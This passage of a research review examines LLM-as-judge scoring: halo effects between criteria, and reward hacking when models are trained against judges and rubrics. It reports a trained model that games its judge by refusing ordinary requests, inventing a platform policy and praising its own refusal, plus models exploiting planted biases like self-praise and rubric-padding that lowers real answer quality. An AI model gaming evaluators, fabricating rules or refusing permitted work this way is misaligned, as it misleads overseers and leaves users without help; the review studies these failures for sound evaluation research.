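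One possible reason is that the 11 judges dominate the joint estimate of each essay's quality. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often agree more with one another than with people. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would score it above the prediction on every trait, and so would appear to have a strong halo. If the judges do dominate the estimate, the matched comparison favours them.

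The evidence is clearer that scoring each competency in a separate call reduces the halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges did this, their median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six improved.

### When scores move together and when they don't

Scores for chat answers on different criteria can be almost interchangeable. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers to 500 difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. The team calls this factor collapse, but some of the correlation could come from real differences in quality between the models that wrote the answers.

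They also tested how well the five scores explained each judge's overall verdict, allowing for interactions between criteria. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, so an overseer would have learned very little about DeepSeek's verdicts from its profile.

Safety behaved differently from the other criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on the same benchmark and found that correctness, completeness and style rose and fell together, while three shared factors explained only 4% of the variation in safety scores. This could mean that safety is a distinct dimension, but only if the safety scores are reliable, because random scores would also be unrelated to the other criteria. Feuer and colleagues found that safety scores were less consistent for some judges and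 more often missing, for example because the judge answered "not applicable".

### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, approach halo through the judge's mistakes. Suppose people give two summaries the same low score for factual consistency. One is poor in every way, and the other is fluent, coherent and relevant. A judge under the influence of a general impression will probably score the first correctly and the second too high. Their measure, CorrGap, looks for this pattern:

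1. Collect texts that people have scored on every dimension, and choose one as the target.
2. Convert the human scores to percentiles, so that a dimension with generally high scores is comparable with one with low scores.
3. For each text, measure how far its percentile on the target is from its average percentile on the other dimensions.
4. Among texts with the same human score on the target, put the half with the largest differences in a "mixed" group and the rest in a "uniform" group.
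5. Correlate the judge's target scores with the human ones in each group, and take the absolute difference between the two correlations.

$$\text{CorrGap} = \left|\,\text{corr}_{\text{uniform}}(s, \hat{s}) - \text{corr}_{\text{mixed}}(s, \hat{s})\,\right|$$

Here $s$ is the human score on the target dimension and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's. Splitting within each score level matters because a wider range of scores would by itself raise a group's correlation.

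To check CorrGap, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into small facts and counts how many the source supports. Fluency can do little to affect this count. With CorrGap multiplied by 100, FactScore's gaps were 5.0 to 5.9 and not statistically significant. Three ordinary judges scoring the same dimension had significant gaps of 12.0 to 22.4. Because the formula takes an absolute value, chance alone produces a gap above zero, so FactScore's gaps are a more realistic baseline than zero.

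The researchers then tested ten models with up to three scoring methods on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Average gaps ranged from 11.9 to 21.7, and every combination of model and method had a significant gap on some dimensions. On all of those dimensions, the judge was less accurate on the mixed texts, for which an overseer most needs a profile.

Better judges did not reliably have smaller gaps. With written analysis before each score, moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised agreement with people from 0.27 to 0.42 on Kendall's τ, but also raised the gap from 16.6 to 18.3. GPT-5.4 Mini best combined accuracy and independence, but still had significant gaps on 13 of 18 dimensions.

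A halo effect in the human scores could distort these results. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed with one another about equally in both groups, which makes such distortion less likely. However, this check would not detect a halo effect that all the annotators shared.

They also tested several remedies. The table shows average gaps for three judges, where lower is better.

| Scoring method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
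|---|---|---|---|
| Written analysis, then a score, one dimension at a time | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore other dimensions | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| All dimensions together | 18.9 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| DimCheck | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

Telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions made almost no difference. Scoring each dimension separately helped Qwen3 considerably but not Gemma 3, so Sunkavalli's remedy may not work for every judge. For all three judges, breaking each dimension into yes-or-no questions reduced the gap on news summaries but increased it on conversations.

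DimCheck, the researchers' remedy, edits the judge's written analysis before the judge scores the text again. If the target is relevance, a model first deletes remarks that concern only coherence, then those that concern only fluency, and so on. This narrowed the gap for all three judges, but only by 10% to 15%, and left their accuracy almost unchanged. The judge still reads the original text when rescoring, so whatever prompted a deleted remark may still affect the new score.

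### What judges register but do not report

A judge's scores might overlap because it can't distinguish the dimensions, or because the distinction is lost when it produces a number. Haldar and colleagues looked inside two open 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, while the models scored news summaries on four criteria. Narayanan used the same summaries and criteria to compare experts with crowdworkers.

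The team recorded each model's internal state just before it gave a score and used a sparse autoencoder to break that state into features. For each criterion, they selected between 42 and 87 features that were active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated high, or on those rated low.

The team selected the features separately on two halves of the data, because a different sample of summaries would yield slightly different features. For the same criterion, the two sets overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen, where 1 is complete overlap. For different criteria, the overlap was only 0.62 in Gemma and 0.40 in Qwen.

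The selected features differed between criteria, which suggests that the models represent different things for each. But the expert ratings used to select the features also changed with the criterion, so even a model whose internal state was identical for all four criteria could yield different features for each. The result therefore shows that the information needed to separate the criteria is present, but not that the judge uses it.

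The judges also separated the four criteria more like the experts than like the crowdworkers, who had rated them almost interchangeably. But neither judge reproduced the experts' pattern of which criteria go together, so a judge can give distinct scores and still distinguish the criteria differently from the people who wrote them.

Haldar and colleagues next trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict expert ratings from each criterion's features. The table shows how closely the probe and the judge's reported score each agree with the experts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

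| Criterion | Gemma, reported | Gemma, probe | Qwen, reported | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better than the judge in seven of eight cases, though the gains on relevance were small enough to be noise. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings. Similar training improved the judge's output, but the probes still did better. The prompt may explain part of the fluency result, because its rubric asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case.

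Li and Chaturvedi had tested the same Gemma model on these summaries and found significant gaps on all four criteria, averaging 24.8. The two studies suggest that some of the overlap arises when the judge converts its internal representations into a score. The evidence is only correlational, so a feature that predicts expert ratings may play no part in the judge's score. Using probes also requires expert ratings and access to the judge's internal states, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

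### Tests on safety dimensions

Most of this evidence concerns essays, summaries and chat answers. Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about safety, but mainly by comparing whole models across benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in results, and three explained 77%. The first was strictness in refusing, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of unnecessary refusals at the other. The second, which TruthfulQA and one other benchmark measured, was almost uncorrelated with the first (0.01).

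Tests that share a name may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks of the same capability ranked models similarly, while benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. The paper notes that these low correlations may reflect complex concepts rather than poorly constructed benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines the same question for individual categories of harm, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a single benchmark, HarmBench, measures one tendency to refuse harmful requests.

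There is some evidence that scores on individual transcripts are reliable. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three judges score automated audits run in the style of Petri, a tool that probes models for bad behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.75 on sycophancy, 0.69 on reward hacking and 0.63 on harmful compliance. It was at most 0.15 on how realistic the scenario seemed, so that score would be of little use even if it measured something separate from the others. Agreement on each dimension doesn't show that the dimensions are distinct, because the same overall impression of a transcript could influence all three judges' scores on every dimension.

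The closest test of whether separate scores measure separate things concerns the parts of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to rate chatbots in written conversations. The ratings supported three related parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In the third study, a model with one general factor fitted the ratings significantly worse. People also trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited, so a single sycophancy score would have hidden these opposite relationships.

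Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations in which the chatbot was told either to flatter or to challenge the user. The table shows how many points higher the flattering chatbots scored, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human figures come from the second and third studies.

| Part of sycophancy | Human raters | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
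| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 and 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 and 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 and 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

Rehani and colleagues conclude that the models can do what human raters do, but the last row gives a reason for doubt. Human ratings showed only a small difference in excitement, while the models' ratings showed one almost as large as for the other two parts. A halo effect would produce this pattern. However, people rated only a subset of the conversations, and the team did not test whether the models' ratings separate into the same three parts.

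No published study appears to have applied the subscore test, residual halo or CorrGap to a judge's scores for deception, sycophancy and other safety dimensions on the same transcripts. A study that did so would need human labels for each dimension and enough mixed cases, such as a flattering answer that is entirely true or a blunt one that contains a lie. Ordinary transcripts may contain few such cases, so researchers might have to write them.

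## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of score

Training changes a model's answers in whatever direction raises its score. The judge soon has to score answers unlike those its developers tested it on, and exploiting an error that hardly mattered on ordinary answers can become the easiest way to raise the score. To detect this, researchers compare the training score with that of a reference judge, a stronger judge that is not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the reference judge's score falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge's errors instead of writing better answers.

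### The rise and fall of a single score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers using its "gold" scores and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

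The gold score first rose and then fell. The team described its path with two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own values for both. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. The team chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

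Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier.

Random error alone would not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing higher-scoring answers yields less improvement than the score suggests, but never a decline. Some of the reward model's errors must therefore have been systematic, so that optimisation could exploit them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

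### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with language-model judges. They first trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the reference judge. They then trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the Qwen3 judges for up to 1,200 steps.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Reference score of the trained models |
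|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric in view | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stays low or falls |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

Most of the models trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually earned the top mark of 9 from their training judge while their reference score dropped. This happened with judges of every size. Larger judges only delayed the drop and let the reference score peak higher first.

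The judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning only seemed to solve the problem. The reference score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster, but when the team read the trained Llama model's outputs, they found that it had stopped answering. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, citing platform policy, and added a line announcing the end of the response. It then praised its refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned exactly this kind of request.

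This trick worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the team added instructions aimed at the pattern. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2%. The models that started from Qwen scored lower on this benchmark.

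A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed outputs poorly predicted the results of training against that judge. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than the ordinary 14B judge did, yet models trained against the 4B judge scored well with gpt-oss-120b and models trained against the 14B judge did not. One likely reason is that a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an answer that exploits the judge also exploits the model it copied. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a related danger, that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

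For the second row, gpt-oss-120b generated a rubric specific to each instruction, but the judge still returned one overall score. Showing criteria to the judge therefore did not prevent reward hacking here. This setup did not test whether separate marks would have prevented it.

### Training against separate criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total was the reward.

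Within each subject, the main runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the team used it only for evaluation.

Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit, and asked how much of that credit was false. They call the answer the exploitation rate:

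$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one. $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits five criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects two of them, the rate is 40%. A credit doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate probably understates the problem.

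| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's total kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. This suggests that the rise in exploitation was not just the result of real improvements running out and leaving more of the judge's ordinary mistakes among the new credits. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation when trained with the weak judge in medicine.

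The team had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 false credits, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judging error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full credit when only part of a criterion is met | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about pregnancy, and the answer says "check with your doctor" |
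| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a kidney function test, and the answer recommends "blood tests" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also hardly changed during training, so the model was finding more errors of the same kinds, not new kinds.

Some of this looks preventable. Criteria that join two requirements with "and" account for most of the first group, and a rubric writer can split them. The judges also marked every criterion in a single call, which Huynh and colleagues found biased GPT-4o heavily towards "yes". Separate calls might have reduced the false credits, but they would have cost more.

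Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also devised a warning sign that uses no outside judge. They show the trained model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This drop shrinks as the model learns to write that way without seeing the rubric. It tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, the training score was still near its highest at the end, so it gave no such warning.

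### Better by the rubric, worse overall

A second failure occurred even with a strong judge. The three panel models compared the medical model trained with that judge against the untrained one. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they could not.

The judges without the rubric also rated five broad qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by about a point. These ratings were in effect a short profile, and they showed what had gone wrong better than the judges' overall preference could.

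Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics rewarded. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

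| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Something is correct or absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

At these weights, the improvement in the first row adds roughly 13 points out of 100 to the total, and the decline in the second row subtracts about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion of the second type, it would have lost only about 4 points. This is an extreme case of compensation, which the ProRubric method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to limit.

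The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones, as the model met more criteria of the first type. The team did not test the explanation by changing the weights and retraining. They also trained each configuration only once, and every reference judgement came from a model. Judges rating conciseness may penalise length more than a patient would.

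The trained model's HealthBench score improved, but this doesn't show which verdict was right, because HealthBench is also a rubric, with 76.1% of its weight on things a response should include.

The decline in quality is not inevitable. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained models on expert rubrics that included penalties as well as requirements. The researchers read a sample of answers from before and after training and found no systematic loss of quality, though a sample could miss a small decline.

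### Planting a bias to see how a model finds it

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

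$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer contains a chosen shortcut and to 0 otherwise. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. The four shortcuts were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed output format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each shortcut on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

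Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the instruction data, the model began to exploit favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matches how often each shortcut already appeared in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of a favoured word were slightly higher in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high. Training reinforces habits that accompany good answers, so the model finds the bonus for them sooner.

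After that, how quickly the model exploited a shortcut seemed to depend on how easily it could produce it. When the team asked for each shortcut directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Use of the format also spread more slowly once hacking had begun.

On the instruction data, training without a planted bias raised the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. This damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, where the judge scored the self-praising model higher (10.5) than the model trained without the bias (8.5).

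CHERRL shows that a rubric total does not cancel out a judge's bias. It gives no reason to think rubrics are more vulnerable than single scores, since a bonus of the same size could be added to an overall rating with similar results.

### Changing which criteria count

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time the model receives a reward. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to one prompt in a given step, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

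Leaving out criteria at random is meant to make narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose two answers each lead their rivals by 4 points, one by 4 on a single criterion and the other by 1 on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The answer that relies on a single criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal. The team offers this as intuition and has not established it as the mechanism.

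Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both marked the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. If Sonnet were only stricter than GPT-4o-mini by a constant amount, its marks could not fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

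That divergence appeared in the ordinary runs. For the 8B medical model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B models.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
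| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a model 10 points better than the average dropout model late in training. Finding that peak requires a reference judge or some other warning sign, whereas dropout needs no extra calls to a judge.

Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates, because one copy can keep rewarding a behaviour after another is left out. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time, and this further improved the reference score. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers had the opposite effect, and the late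 medical score was 27.0, lower than in the ordinary run.

Each condition had only one run. Claude also graded answers against rubrics, so its score might not reflect the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding exploits before a model can learn them. The method starts with a rubric that a language model has written for one question. An attacker then writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia can still pass if the rubric checks only the name.

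A quality judge confirms that the defect is real and matters. A repair agent then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better wording rather than more criteria.

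Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers across nine test sets was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best rival method. Both parts of the attack contributed, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects and no judge confirmed them. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style.

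This is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the team did not track a reference score over long training. The quality judge, the attacker and the repair agent also ran on the same language model, so a defect that this model cannot detect would probably remain after every round. Chen and colleagues survey other systems that keep adding criteria during training as new exploits appear.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

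A judge can rank bad answers well and still be a poor guide for training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain this with the formula for an ideally trained model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's. The reward is $r$, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the starting model's answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, then 63% of the trained model's answers come from the starting model's top-scoring tenth, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore affect the trained model much more than mistakes in ranking poor ones.

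Rubrics are often weakest at telling excellent answers apart, because several may meet every criterion and tie. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics and then refined them by looking for differences between two strong answers. When the pairs of answers came from Qwen3-8B, whose answers were relatively good, the original rubrics picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred only 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Four rounds of refinement using strong answers raised this to 49.2%. On pairs from a weaker model, accuracy started at 66.2% and rose less, to 68.9%.

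Refining the rubrics with strong and varied answers also delayed overoptimisation. In health and finance, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics held their gains much longer. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but scores on two benchmarks with expert rubrics followed the same pattern.

The formula applies to single scores too. A trained reward model also needs examples of excellent answers, which the model in training rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from other models did not make a Bradley–Terry reward model better at guiding training, though they acknowledge that other teams have succeeded with as many as 20 million. This result favours written criteria when examples are scarce.

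### How close researchers have come to a fair comparison

A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one against an overall score and the other against separate scores from the same judge. Both would use equal computation, and training would continue until quality began to fall. Several experiments come close, but none meets all of these conditions. Viswanathan and colleagues used the same judge for both kinds of score and got better results with the separate scores, which came from a checklist. However, the checklist needed more computation, and the models learned from pairs selected in advance, so they had little chance to find answers that fooled the judge. Liu and colleagues kept the judge and the training the same and added a rubric, but did not ask the judge for separate scores.

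*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single score for the whole rubric with a reward that adds one criterion at a time. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The full method also compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The fiction figures are win rates against the untrained model, judged by GPT-5.2, and the health figures are improvements on HealthBench.

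| Reward | Fiction | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, each answer scored alone | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Whole rubric, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added one at a time, each answer scored alone | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Criteria added one at a time, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Adding criteria one at a time helped considerably on health questions, but it helped on fiction only when the judge also compared answers. The team suggests that health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can apply them reliably without comparing answers. Adding criteria one at a time changes both the schedule and the number of scores, so the table cannot show which of the two helped on health. The computation was also unequal, because with eight answers per prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements per criterion, while scoring each answer once takes eight.

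In a smaller experiment in the same work, the team trained models with a single named criterion, such as plot coherence, as the whole reward. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell, so the score was overoptimised even though the criterion had a readable name.

### Whether the protection comes from the criteria or from a second judge

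One argument for separate criteria is that their errors average out. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that when each mark has independent random error, the average becomes more accurate as criteria are added, but it adds that systematic or correlated errors do not shrink in this way. In the dropout experiments, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes favoured the model being trained, so averaging more of its marks would not have helped much. For the 8B medical model late in training, GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected about 40% of all criteria, while the opposite mistake never exceeded 3.1% in the team's breakdown by criterion.

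Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment tests the rival explanation more directly because it kept the criteria the same and changed only the judge. The medical exploitation rate ended at 65% with the weak judge and never rose above 21% with the strong one. Much of a rubric's apparent safety may therefore come from the accuracy of the judge applying it.

One comparison between studies favours separate criteria. The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical study was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Liu and colleagues' Llama fooled with false refusals. When gpt-oss-120b marked individual criteria, its totals stayed close to the panel's. A false refusal would presumably fail most criteria that require specific facts. But Liu and colleagues' model took at least 700 steps to perfect its false refusals, while the medical results run only to around step 450, so longer training might have produced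 something similar.

A second judge protects a model from this damage only if developers stop training when the judge's score falls or make the reward depend on an independent check. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, a model earns rubric points only when its final answer is correct. Without that condition, average performance fell from 59.0 to 57.1, even though the combined reward was higher. Chen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for programming, in which rubric points bring no net reward unless the code works.

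A second judge that had no part in the training can still miss a problem. GPT-4.1 had no connection with the training in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but the false refusals fooled it anyway. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, three new judges missed a problem when they used the rubric, then revealed it by reversing their verdict when they judged without the rubric. A developer who trains on a rubric would therefore learn more from a reference judge that does not see it. Even such a judge would not have caught the Llama model, whose refusals the researchers discovered by reading the answers themselves.

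## How separate scores are combined into one decision

Anyone who uses a profile for training or for a release decision has to combine its scores. Some researchers take a middle position, keeping the separate scores readable but replacing the fixed weighted sum with another rule. Their distrust of sums is fairly new, because sums have a good record when used to judge people.

### Why adding up scores earned trust

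Hospitals assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. They add the points and use the total instead of a general impression.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes presented evidence that even crude formulas of this kind predict numerical outcomes better than an expert's intuition does. These crude formulas are improper linear models, which set the weights in a simple way, for instance by making them all equal. A proper linear model instead gives each predictor the weight that best predicts some outcome, such as a graduate student's grades.

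Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, which compares how often a couple has sex with how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of the method, which is to choose predictors with some validity, put them on comparable scales, and add them with equal weights. The resulting score is likely to predict new cases as accurately as one whose weights were optimal for the original sample.

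Later reviews compared formulas with experts on a larger scale. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of hiring and university admissions. Experts who combined the information in their heads made consistently worse predictions than formulas did, even when they knew the jobs and organisations. For job performance, a formula improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract on Decision Science News. The advantage was smaller in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), which reviewed studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies.

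The cases behind these results were not optimised against the formula, but a model's outputs in training are. A job applicant can polish a CV but can't submit thousands of versions and see the score of each, which is roughly what reinforcement learning allows a model to do. The formulas also had to predict something that researchers could measure later, such as job performance, while a rubric total usually has no later outcome to check it against.

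### A sum under training pressure

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the model on two scales. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

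Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

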